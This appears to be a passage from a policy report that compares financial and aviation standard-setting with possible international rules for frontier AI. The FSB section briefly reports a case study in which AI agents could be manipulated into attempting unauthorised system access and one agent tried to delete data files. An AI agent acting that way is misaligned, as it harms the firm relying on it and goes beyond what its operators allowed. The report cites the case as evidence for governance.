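The most common complaint about the two financial regimes is that non-members have to follow rules they did not write. Ghana, for example, belongs to GIABA, the regional body for West Africa, but not to the FATF, and it must still be evaluated against the FATF's Recommendations.

The FATF gives GIABA and the other regional bodies more than observer status. They can attend closed sessions of the Plenary and join its working groups, and they commit to helping develop the standards. However, the Plenary consists only of FATF members, so only they have to agree for it to reach consensus. The regional bodies also commit to endorsing the Recommendations and other policy "as determined by the FATF". Ghana can therefore argue its case through GIABA, which also represents the rest of West Africa, but it cannot hold out for a change as France or India can.

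Non-members have made no such promise to the Basel Committee, but many of them adopt its standards anyway. The Committee discusses new initiatives with them at an early stage through its Basel Consultative Group. They may also join some working groups as observers. Bank supervisors from around the world meet at a conference every two years.

Early consultation is probably worth more to non-members than the public comment period, because members have already made their main compromises by the time a draft is published. A non-member consulted early can point out that a rule would need ten specialist inspectors when its whole authority employs twenty people, though members can still ignore the advice. States have less reason to complain of exclusion in ICAO, where every state can comment on drafts, vote for the Council and register disapproval.

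An AI regime would have a practical reason to listen to countries without frontier developers. Many harmful incidents will happen there, and the regime will learn of them only if the local authorities report them. If the reporting form is written for authorities that can inspect the model, an official in Accra who has only a victim's screenshots may not be able to fill it in.

### Treaty or soft law

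Treaties can be slow to change. In October 2016 states signed an amendment to the Chicago Convention that would enlarge the ICAO Council from 36 members to 40. It needed ratification by 128 states, and Ecuador became the 128th almost ten years later, on 12 June 2026, according to ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). A two-thirds majority on the Council will rise from 24 votes to 27.

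Soft law does not need ratification, so the Basel Committee and the FATF can change a standard at a single meeting, without treaty votes in national parliaments. Regulators may also accept stricter rules if a breach would not violate international law. But a new government can abandon a soft standard more easily than a treaty, and other countries have less reason to rely on it.

Microsoft observes that formal treaties were more likely to gain support when ICAO was founded, whereas formal and informal organisations now coordinate and compete over the same policies. That describes the present fairly, but ICAO's procedure shows that a treaty need not slow down technical rulemaking. States agreed on the Council's powers in 1944, and no parliament has to ratify a new annex. An AI treaty could likewise cover the few things that should seldom change, such as the duty to report a dangerous incident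 and the right of evaluators to examine a national regulator, and leave the tests to a council. Until governments are willing to sign such a treaty, soft law is the only quick way to begin.

### Detailed requirements or outcomes

A standard can prescribe what to do or what to achieve. The Basel Committee's minimum capital ratio and ICAO's carbon dioxide standard for aircraft are both detailed, numerical requirements. Such rules are relatively easy to check, apply equally across countries, and give inexperienced supervisors specific steps to follow. But a firm may meet the letter of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose, and the rule goes out of date when the technology changes.

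Standards that specify outcomes last longer. For example, "investigators can find out who owns a company" applies whether the records are on paper or in a database. But evaluators must judge whether a country has achieved the outcome, which takes more work and leaves more room for argument. In 2019, the FATF's ministers said it was the first global standard-setter to assess how effectively countries apply their legal frameworks as well as whether they have them, and called the work "unprecedented and challenging".

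The Basel Committee allows a member to depart from the literal text of a standard if it cannot avoid doing so, but the member's rule should then match both the standard and its outcome as closely as possible. For example, a country whose company law has no exact counterpart to a type of share in the standard might accept a different instrument that absorbs losses equally well.

In AI the difference is sharper because the products change so fast. A rule that a model must not give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon would probably still make sense in ten years, while a rule that it must fail a particular set of 300 laboratory questions might be useless by next year. But a regulator can check the score on the 300 questions in an afternoon, whereas lawyers could argue for months over what counts as "substantial help". An AI standard will probably need both a lasting rule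 about outcomes and a list of tests that somebody has the authority to revise quickly.

### From first proposal to applicability

ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt an amendment after it is first proposed. Member states then need time to object and to prepare. The *effective date* is when the amendment enters into force, and the *applicability date* is when states are supposed to start following it.

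Amendment 174 to Annex 1, the annex on personnel licensing, shows how the stages add up. Some states had formally agreed to validate each other's pilot licences automatically, and the amendment was meant to bring this practice into line with the rules. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority's *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* gives the dates that the Air Navigation Commission proposed to the Council, and ICAO's typical figure supplies an estimate for the start:

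| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First proposal | About early 2015, if the drafting took the typical two years |
| Proposal before the Council for adoption | Early 2017 |
| Effective date | July 2017 |
| Applicability date | 9 November 2017 |

The whole process, from the first proposal to the applicability date, would have taken about two years and eight months for an amendment that made an existing practice legal. Leading AI companies now release new frontier models every few months. At one release every three months, a company would release about ten models in that time, and countries might still need to change their own laws.

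More ambitious rules take longer to apply. ICAO's carbon dioxide standard became effective in July 2017 and applicable on 1 January 2018, as Payload Asia reported. International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* adds that the standard would cover new designs from 2020 and designs already in production from 2023, and that manufacturers could keep building non-compliant aircraft until 2028. Such a long transition is reasonable when a manufacturer builds the same aircraft for decades, but an AI company may retire a model before even a two-year transition ends.

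Applicability dates can also be hard to change. At ICAO's 41st Assembly, the United States, with Thailand's support, complained that moving one after publication requires another amendment.

An AI body could save some time by consulting for weeks instead of months, but it would save more by exempting some changes from the full procedure. The Basel Committee's shorter consultation for technical amendments is a modest precedent. Governments could agree on the duty to test for cyberattack capabilities and let a technical committee replace a test as soon as most models had mastered it. But the choice of test partly determines how strict the rule is, so the committee would have real power. If a majority of member states could overturn its decisions, as in ICAO, they would keep some control without delaying every update.

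### What an AI standard could specify now

Governments already have some common texts to build on. According to Microsoft, the G7 agreed in October 2023 on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and the OECD then began developing a way to monitor those that adopt it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Several frontier developers have also tied their deployment decisions to capability thresholds, but each company sets its own, so passing one company's threshold may mean something quite different from passing another's.

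An international standard could probably go further in four areas where a regulator can check what a company has done. The Finland–Norway call asks for action on several of them. The requirements below are examples of the level of detail that would be possible:

| Area | A requirement that a regulator could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the listed tests before release, record the settings, and let an outside team repeat them | Which score makes a model safe enough to release |
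| Incident reports | Report listed types of incident to the national regulator within 72 hours | Whether the model caused the harm, if people and other software were also involved |
| Security | Restrict and log access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Whether the measures would stop a well-funded foreign intelligence service |
| Risk assessments | Have senior management sign a written assessment before training and again before release | How likely the worst outcomes are |

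The standard could also specify who may carry out the tests. A firm that depends on an AI company for its income has a reason to be lenient. According to Dave and colleagues, independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions on access to models, payment and when an evaluator should step aside.

The last column of the table is harder to standardise because there is no agreed unit of AI safety. A bank supervisor can calculate a capital ratio from the accounts, even if the risk weights can be disputed. A model's test score depends on its instructions, its tools and how much computing power it may use to answer. Dave and colleagues list other documented problems: test questions leak into the training data, companies optimise for the score, and a test may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model that scores badly on questions about viruses might still help a persistent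 amateur in other ways.

Keeping the test secret is an obvious remedy, and Dave and colleagues examined it in a simulation. They modelled six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. For each test they calculated

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the test

A positive gap means the test overstates what customers get. Withholding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and Dave and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. It also concerns customer satisfaction more than public danger. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that secrecy alone would make a score trustworthy.

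Secret tests would also be hard to reconcile with the way the three regimes consult. The Basel Committee publishes its drafts so that banks and other countries can find mistakes, but an AI body could not publish its test questions without spoiling them. It could publish the test's purpose, conditions and scoring method, and show the questions to a small group of cleared experts from different countries.

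For now, an international standard could require companies to collect and disclose evidence about how dangerous their models are, but a universal safety threshold would be premature. Such a procedural rule is weaker than the 8% capital ratio, since a company could follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. But it would give national regulators comparable evidence, which they need before they can agree on a threshold.

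### Voluntary guidance as an alternative

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among authorities from 24 jurisdictions, recently chose to issue sound practices on AI rather than a standard. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and invited comments until 22 July. That gave the industry six weeks, less than half the Basel Committee's usual period. The final version followed on 15 October. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB was delivering it to the G20's finance ministers and central-bank governors at the request of the G20's American presidency.

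DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the final version as 12 voluntary practices, four on governing the whole organisation and eight on managing AI from selection to use. For example, a bank should keep records of its AI use, supervise autonomous systems more closely, and prepare for an outside supplier to fail. After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files.

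The FSB has no power to make binding law, but its decision to call these "practices" still matters. Basel standards are also soft law, but members promise to adopt them and undergo reviews. The FSB goes no further than strongly encouraging the boards and senior managers of financial institutions to consult its practices. In announcing the draft, the FSB (2026) said that it did not intend to establish an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. It had also not designed the practices for the risks that had recently emerged from frontier models, though some of the practices would help address them.

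Such flexibility makes sense when banks use AI for very different things. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon) describes a midsize bank that cut the time needed to draft a credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, using a tool that extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy. That accuracy may be acceptable if a loan officer checks every figure, but it would be reckless if the tool approved loans by itself. A fixed minimum of 95% would have banned both uses, and a minimum of 80% would have allowed both.

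Voluntary guidance may also become less voluntary over time. Freas and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, expect the practices to influence supervisors, and they advise financial institutions to compare their own controls with the practices. A law firm benefits when clients take new guidance seriously, but the prediction is plausible because a supervisor who is unsure what to ask a bank about AI now has a list of 12 subjects.

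A frontier AI regime could begin in the same way, by publishing good practice within a few months and turning parts of it into a standard once the measurements improve. However, this approach suits banks better than AI developers. An insurer whose AI agent deletes its files bears much of the damage itself, so it has reason to follow sensible advice. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital abroad may bear very little of the damage. If the practice is voluntary, the developer's regulator has made no promise that the hospital's government can hold it to.

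## Putting the standard into national law

A regulator that has promised to apply a standard must still turn it into a rule that binds firms in its own country. How long that takes depends largely on who has to act.

Bank supervisors can often turn most of a capital standard into binding rules themselves. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes Basel standards into its own rulebook. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issue matching rules after public comment. The European Union, however, needs a regulation that both the Parliament and the Council of member governments approve.

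Countries usually need a statute to apply the FATF's standards, because the standards concern crimes, company law and the duties of whole professions. The FATF extended its Recommendations to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2003. Australia's parliament passed a law covering these professions in November 2024, and their new duties began in July 2026. Until then, nobody in Australia could supervise them for money laundering.

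In aviation, a national authority can rewrite each ICAO annex as domestic regulations, as the United States does, or national law can refer to the annex. Referring to the annex "as amended" is the fastest method, because later amendments apply automatically. But it also lets an international body change domestic law without a domestic vote, which many legislatures would not allow on a sensitive subject.

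### Declaring differences in aviation

ICAO's standards bind a state unless it has notified ICAO of a difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention. ICAO (2024) calls this "conditional binding force". When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from the adoption to give notice. ICAO's online filing system has three categories of difference: a stricter rule, a different rule that serves the same purpose, and a weaker rule (European Commission, 2025).

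The notice matters because other countries rely on it. Suppose a country requires less clear ground beside its runways than the standard does. A foreign airline that knows this can train its crews for it or choose another airport, but one that doesn't know will assume the runway meets the standard.

Many states do not reliably notify ICAO of differences between their national rules and its standards. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) reports audit results showing that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. According to ICAO, most of the states that failed to do so had no internal procedure for it, and nobody at the aviation authority had the job of comparing each amendment with national law and consulting the other ministries involved.

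According to *Implementation of Annex 9* (Frederick, 2018), fewer than 50 states answered ICAO's letters about amendments to the annex, which covers border formalities such as passport checks. ICAO therefore did not know whether many countries were applying most of it. Of 21 states in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, 12 had not started the online compliance checklist. A letter solely about Interpol's database of stolen passports drew replies from 70 of 192 states. States probably report better on flight safety, because border formalities involve customs, immigration and health officials who may never have heard of ICAO. The problem also affects richer countries. *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (ECAC, 2025) describes a July 2025 workshop, attended by 15 European states, on how to report where their rules differ from the same annex.

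Under Article 38, a state's silence can therefore mean either that it complies fully or that its officials have not read the letter. An AI regime could avoid this ambiguity by requiring every country to reply, even if only to report "no difference", and by publishing "unknown" for those that do not. It should also keep the form short, because if the standard changes every few months, a small regulator could easily spend more time filing differences than supervising companies.

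### The last part of Basel III

Basel III is the set of bank standards that the Basel Committee wrote after the financial crisis of 2008. The last part, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, limits how far banks can reduce their capital by using their own risk models. Its central device is the *output floor*:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (models' result) and (72.5% × standard formula's result)

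Suppose the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give $60 billion. Without the floor, an 8% capital requirement would be $4.8 billion. The floor raises the bank's risk-weighted assets to $72.5 billion and the requirement to $5.8 billion.

The package also includes new rules for market risk, the risk that shares, bonds and derivatives held for trading will lose value. The Committee finished those rules in January 2019. Members first agreed to apply the standards by January 2022, then moved the date to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic.

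By 30 September 2026, 47% of member jurisdictions had completed the package, according to the Basel Committee, which left Russia out of the count. Three quarters had published all the rules. The progress varied a great deal by subject:

| Part of the package | Share of member jurisdictions where it applies |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment (losses on derivatives when the other party's credit worsens) | Nearly 70% |
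| Market risk | More than 40% |

The share depends heavily on how it is measured. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reports that the Committee's governing body put it at about 75% in March 2026, but that included jurisdictions that would "shortly" apply the standards. Both figures also count jurisdictions rather than banking business, so the United States, home to several of the world's largest trading banks, counts the same as a country whose banks trade mainly at home.

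The Committee expects the package to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027. All but a few members have announced start dates of April 2027 or earlier. Even if they keep to those dates, the full package will have taken more than nine years from agreement to application.

### Why the American rules are late

In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026) and by about 19% for the largest. The industry campaigned against the plan. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which favours lighter requirements, reports more than 350 comment letters and cites warnings that lending would move outside the regulated banks. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal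 Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version that would have raised the requirement for the largest banks by 9%, but the agencies never adopted it.

Barr gave up the post in early 2025, though he remained a governor, and Michelle Bowman succeeded him. On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement that would lower capital requirements. Together with changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, it would cut the largest banks' requirement for common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, by 4.8%. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, puts the cut at nearly $88 billion and argues against it. Across the banking system, the ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets would fall from 13.4% to about 12.9%.

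Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, dissented from the Federal Reserve's 6–1 vote and counted more than 20 material departures that weaken the Basel III standard. The clearest is in market risk, where the American proposal drops the output floor and makes the standard formula a ceiling. If a bank's models produce a trading capital requirement of $120 million and the standard formula produces $100 million, the bank may hold $100 million. If its models produce $60 million, the market-risk rule has no floor to raise the figure. The Basel Committee introduced the floor to stop banks from gaining too much from optimistic models, so dropping it defeats the rule's purpose as well as departing from its wording.

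The final rule was still not out on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on it by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The March proposal had not set a date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Almost four years after the agreed deadline, a foreign regulator still could not tell its banks when their American competitors would face the new rules.

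### How the delay spread

The EU and the United Kingdom repeatedly changed their plans while they waited:

| Date | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Proposes higher capital | | |
| July 2024 | | Moves market-risk rules to January 2026 | |
| September 2024 | Outlines a softer version | | Moves the package to January 2026 |
| January 2025 | | | Moves the package to January 2027 |
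| June 2025 | | Moves market-risk rules to January 2027 | |
| January 2026 | | | Confirms 2027, but moves market-risk models to 2028 |
| March 2026 | Proposes lower capital | | |
| June 2026 | | Adopts three years of relief from January 2027 | |

When the Bank of England delayed the Basel rules by a year in January 2025, it cited competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about when the United States would implement them. The government was pressing regulators to support growth, according to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*. A year later the PRA published its final policy but deferred the new requirements for market-risk models to January 2028, as A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) reports. This deferral also required government legislation. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional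 Provision Regulations 2026* (2026) describes the draft instrument, which would let banks keep using their existing models during 2027.

In January 2025, the EU began applying all of Basel III except the market-risk rules. EU law allowed the European Commission to postpone those rules by up to two years and soften them for up to three if other countries deviated significantly from the standard. The Commission postponed them for the full two years. In June 2026, it adopted the softer rules, and the Parliament and the Council then had three months, extendable by another three, to object.

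The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) sets out the competitive reasoning. Banks can easily sell trading services across borders, whereas a Spanish family is much less likely to look for a mortgage in New York. Suppose a Spanish exporter wants a currency derivative, and the new rules raise the capital a bank must hold against it from $10 million to $13 million. If shareholders expect a 10% return, the bank must earn another $300,000 a year from the deal. If a bank in Madrid charges the exporter more to cover this, it may lose the business to a bank in New York that is still under the old rules.

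The adoption figures support the Commission's explanation, although foreign delay can also be an excuse for governments whose own banks dislike a rule. Credit-risk rules, which cover mortgages and ordinary loans, apply in about 85% of jurisdictions, while market-risk rules apply in fewer than half. The delay is greatest where customers can most easily go abroad. Competition cannot explain the whole difference, because the market-risk standard was finished later and needs more data.

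Delay also made early adoption more expensive. Banks must hold extra capital for risks they cannot model reliably because they have too few observed prices. Data companies could sell them more prices, but few banks had adopted the new models, so the companies had little reason to develop the service. An early adopter would therefore have held extra capital because of a data shortage that later adopters might never face. The Commission cites this shortage as a reason for relief.

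Besides waiting, the Commission reduced the number of price observations that banks need, made one test of their models advisory, and introduced a multiplier that offsets any increase in capital for the banks affected. It aimed the changes at points where other countries had departed from the standard or were "extremely likely" to do so. An American proposal that might still change was therefore already influencing European rules. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission intended to start work on permanent amendments. By September, the PRA was trying to follow American changes to the rules on models, according to Wilkes (2026) in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*.

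Officials in both the UK and the EU said they would not join a race to the bottom. Sam Woods, the Bank of England's deputy governor, warned against one in the same month that the PRA announced its delay to 2027. EUbusiness' *Basel III market risk prudential requirements postponed* reports that Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's financial services commissioner, made a similar promise when the EU postponed its rules for the second time. A delay need not weaken a rule permanently. The PRA, for example, shortened the transition so that its rules would still apply in full from January 2030, as originally planned. The EU's relief is harder to reconcile with the promise.

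Canada and Japan did not wait for the United States and had applied the market-risk standard by mid-2024. The competitive argument for delay may also be weaker than banks suggest. Kress notes that American banks have earned higher returns on equity than European ones since at least 2015, despite higher capital requirements. But returns also depend on other factors, including the strength of the American economy. Governments, in any case, have acted as if the argument were sound. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that two banks already under the new rules, Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS, believe their regulators could still follow the softer American approach. A large member's retreat from a standard can therefore put pressure on countries that have already complied.

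### Firms that the rule leaves out

A country can also adopt a standard on time but apply it to too few firms. In 2019, American regulators adjusted capital and liquidity requirements to banks' size and risk. The board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation approved the rule three to one, according to RegReport's *Tailoring of capital, liquidity rules for banks adopted on split vote* (2019).

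Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, which put it in one of the lighter regulatory categories. It did not have to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and it could ignore some unrealised losses when it calculated its capital. As interest rates rose, its long-term bonds lost value. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

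The Federal Reserve's review estimated that, under the pre-2019 rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The shortfall would have given supervisors an early warning, though it might not have prevented such a fast run. Stricter adoption of Basel III would still have missed some of the bank's losses, because the standard does not count losses on bonds classified as investments to be held to maturity. Kress explains that the bank had classified billions of dollars of bonds this way, so their losses did not reduce its reported capital.

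The United States had probably not broken its promise, because Basel standards apply to internationally active banks and each country has some freedom to decide which banks those are. The 2026 proposal would close part of the gap by making large regional banks count unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, a change Barr supports. But according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), the proposal's main framework is for banks with at least $700 billion of assets, more than three times what Silicon Valley Bank had.

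### Rules on paper

The political scientist Andrew Walter popularised the term *mock compliance* for formally adopting an international standard but not following it in practice. He studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when foreign lenders and the International Monetary Fund wanted them to adopt Western financial rules. A government might, for example, require banks to report bad loans while its supervisor let them lend insolvent customers enough to keep up their payments, so that the loans never counted as bad.

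Walter argued that mock compliance is most likely when real compliance would be expensive for local firms and hard for outsiders to verify. Both conditions would often hold for frontier AI. A safety test that delays a model by three months is expensive, and a foreign government cannot see whether the regulator read the results.

Adoption figures such as Basel's 47% count rules in force, so they do not measure enforcement. In aviation, ICAO audits both legislation and enforcement. Judging by the results in ICAO (2025), states appear to score better on their aviation laws than on resolving safety problems.

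A government can also make a rule ineffective after adopting it, as the United States did with company ownership. In 2016 the FATF judged the United States non-compliant with its standard on company ownership, because people could form companies in American states without naming the real owners. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The Treasury expected the act to require about 32 million companies to report their owners, starting in January 2024. In March 2024 the FATF raised the American rating by two grades, to "largely compliant".

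One year later the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, so the law applied only to foreign companies registered to do business there. It said it wanted to spare small businesses the burden. The burden was real for an honest family firm, but the exemption also covered the anonymous American shell companies that had been the main reason for the law.

The statute remained in force throughout, so anyone who checked only whether the United States had an ownership-reporting law would have noticed no change. An AI regime should therefore record how many companies and models a rule covers, as well as the title of the law. It should also require countries to report new exemptions promptly, because the next evaluation may be years away and a country could keep a favourable rating until then for a rule that no longer applies.

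### The case for national variation

Some departures from a standard make sense. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) gives the example of credit ratings. Basel rules let banks use agencies' ratings to decide how risky a loan is, but American law forbids regulators to rely on them, so the United States needs another way to recognise a safe borrower. Bowman also notes that the largest departure in the American proposal raises capital requirements. It would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, which Basel III still allows in many cases. She would question American membership of a committee that demanded "blind adherence" whatever the local circumstances.

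This defence works well for the credit-ratings rule, where the regulator faces a legal obstacle and is seeking a similar result by other means. It is weaker for the ceiling on market-risk capital, because nothing particular to American law requires the ceiling and American banks trade in the same markets as their foreign competitors. Bowman suggests asking whether a policy is reasonable for American institutions rather than whether it matches the international standard. But if every member considered only what was reasonable for its own institutions, members could no longer rely on one another to meet the common minimum.

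R Street Institute has a more basic objection: it doubts that any committee of regulators can calculate the right amount of capital better than markets can. If that is correct, it is an argument against any minimum, national or global. Markets react to risk quickly, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors reacted only when it was too late to save the bank.

A practical test for a national departure from the international rule is whether a local fact makes the rule unsuitable and whether the substitute gives at least as much protection. Under an AI standard, a country whose privacy law prevents developers from sharing users' conversations with foreign evaluators might let a domestic laboratory examine them instead. A country that only wants its companies to release models sooner would fail the test. Countries could submit their reasons with the notice of difference so that others could challenge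 them.

### Laws that could carry an AI standard

At the end of 2026, several jurisdictions already have laws into which a common standard could fit, at least in part:

| Law | Relevant duties | How a common standard could enter | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models | Technical standards and codes of practice; the Commission can also adjust the threshold for coverage | Does not cover military or national-security uses |
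| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Developers must explain how they incorporate international standards | Prescribes no common test |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | State regulation | Covers one state of a federal country |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above a computing threshold must assess and manage risks | Government decree | The government promised a grace period before imposing fines |
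| China's measures on generative AI | Certain public services need a security assessment and must register their algorithms | Rules from the cyberspace regulator | Directed largely at content and public services |

The EU has the strongest existing law for adopting the standard. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The EU could adopt a common method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack through a technical standard, without new legislation. China's regulator could probably act quickly too, but its existing measures would have to be extended to models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones.

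The United States is the hardest case among the leading AI powers. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so regulation comes mainly from the states. Their laws apply to the main developers, several of which are based in California. But a state cannot commit the country internationally, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign government relying on California's law would have to consider how long that law would last.

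Together, these laws could already support common forms for incident reports, shared test methods and written risk assessments, but none would easily support an international limit on training or a requirement to obtain a licence before training begins.

Legislators need to choose carefully which models and developers a law covers. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds spare small companies, as the 2019 banking rule did, and have the same weakness, since a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. Thresholds also become outdated. Bowman has complained that some American banking thresholds have not changed in four decades. A computing threshold could become outdated within a year,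 so someone needs the power to change it without new legislation.

### Would AI rules spread more slowly than bank rules?

Whether a strict national rule puts domestic companies at a disadvantage depends partly on whether it applies to a product or to the company that makes it. A bank's home country sets the capital requirement for the whole bank, so a strict country puts its own banks at a disadvantage wherever they trade. The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market, so an American developer that sells in France has the same duties as a French one. Europe can therefore adopt a strict testing rule without putting its own developers at a disadvantage in their home market. The main competitive risk is that foreign developers will release their best models in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all.

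Rules on training are more like capital requirements. If France required a licence before a large training run and the United States did not, a French company would fall behind American rivals in every market. The lost ground could also be harder to recover. A bank that gives up some trading income for a year can win customers back later, but a government may fear that a year's delay in AI would deprive it of a lasting military or economic lead. Governments are therefore probably more likely to delay putting such rules into law than they are with banking rules.

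Partial adoption would also achieve less in AI than in banking. When Canada applies the market-risk standard, Canadian banks become safer even if American banks do not. If 20 countries without a frontier developer adopted a rule on frontier training, no frontier training run would change. The United States and China would both have to adopt the rule, and either could cite the other's delay to justify its own, as the EU and the United Kingdom cited the American delay on the market-risk standard.

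Because only a few states lead in AI, they can make their commitments conditional on each other more easily than 28 jurisdictions can. The EU's market-risk law let the Commission delay the rules when others fell behind. An AI law could instead take effect automatically once named countries had passed equivalent rules, so each legislature could vote without fear of going first. The rules would still not take effect until the slowest country had passed its own, so this arrangement would suit limits on training better than incident reporting, which is useful even if only one country requires it.

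## Relying on another country's supervisor

Once countries have put a common standard into law, each can save work by trusting the others' supervisors. Aviation and banking regulators have done this for decades, and both had to change their practice after that trust proved misplaced.

### Certificates for aircraft and for designs

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's crew licences and the airworthiness certificates of individual aircraft, provided the country of registration met ICAO's minimum requirements. ICAO's USOAP audits and the American ratings of foreign aviation authorities give some idea of whether it did.

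The article does not require countries to accept a foreign *type certificate*, which approves a design that the manufacturer may use to build hundreds of aircraft. For example, if a Portuguese airline buys a Boeing and registers it in Portugal, Portugal must issue the airworthiness certificate, and it can do so only if the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approved the design.

EASA does not start from scratch. An importing authority *validates* the home authority's type certificate, roughly as follows:

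1. The home authority examines the design and passes the manufacturer's application to the importing authority.
2. The importing authority chooses what to examine itself, typically new technology, unusual features and points on which its own rules differ.
3. It accepts the home authority's findings on everything else.
4. It issues its own approval, sometimes with extra conditions.

Agreements between authorities, such as the one between the United States and the EU that took effect in 2011, set how much each side will recheck. They can save regulators a great deal of time. Suppose certifying an airliner takes 100,000 hours and 20 other authorities import it. Repeating all the work would take them 2 million hours, while checking 3% each would take 60,000. However, an importing authority chooses its 3% based largely on what the manufacturer and the home authority tell it about the design, so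 if they leave out something important, it probably won't know to check it.

### Herstatt and the Concordat

A bank can operate in many countries, so its home and host supervisors have to agree on what each will supervise. No such agreement existed when West German supervisors withdrew Bankhaus Herstatt's licence on 26 June 1974, after the bank had lost heavily on foreign exchange.

*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes how the failure of Herstatt, only Germany's 35th largest bank, disrupted payments across several financial centres. The supervisors closed it after the German banking day, when New York was still open. Banks that had bought dollars from Herstatt had already paid in Deutschmarks and did not receive the dollars. A bank that had paid DM 25 million for $10 million could lose the whole sum.

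New York's banks responded by holding back payments until money had come in, and on 1 July their clearing house began letting banks recall international payments the morning after sending them. London's clearing banks refused conditional payments from the continent. By late July, Charterhouse Japhet, a London merchant bank, could not get currency quotes in Switzerland, and in Germany it could deal normally in Hamburg but not in Frankfurt.

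The Basel Committee responded with the *Concordat* of 1975, which divided the supervision of banks' foreign offices between home and host authorities. Its basic rule was that no foreign banking office should escape supervision. The Committee kept the text from the public for more than five years, according to *International Banking* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The Concordat dealt with only part of what had gone wrong. Herstatt had a supervisor, and the German authorities had received early and repeated warnings about its dealings but had done little. Agreeing which authority is responsible for a bank does not make that authority act. The Concordat also left the payment problem unsolved, and central banks and the industry took about three decades to fix it. Banks can now use a system that pays out one currency only when it receives the other.

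The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the first Concordat and divided the work in more detail:

| Foreign office | Solvency (can it cover its debts?) | Liquidity (can it pay on time?) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, legally part of the parent bank | Mainly the home supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor |
| Subsidiary, a separate local company | Both | Mainly the host supervisor |
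| Joint venture of several banks | Mainly the country of incorporation | Mainly the country of incorporation |

A branch cannot be solvent if its parent is insolvent, so the home supervisor takes the lead on solvency. The host supervisor knows the local money market, so it takes the lead on liquidity. Both have to watch foreign exchange, the source of Herstatt's losses.

### BCCI and consolidated supervision

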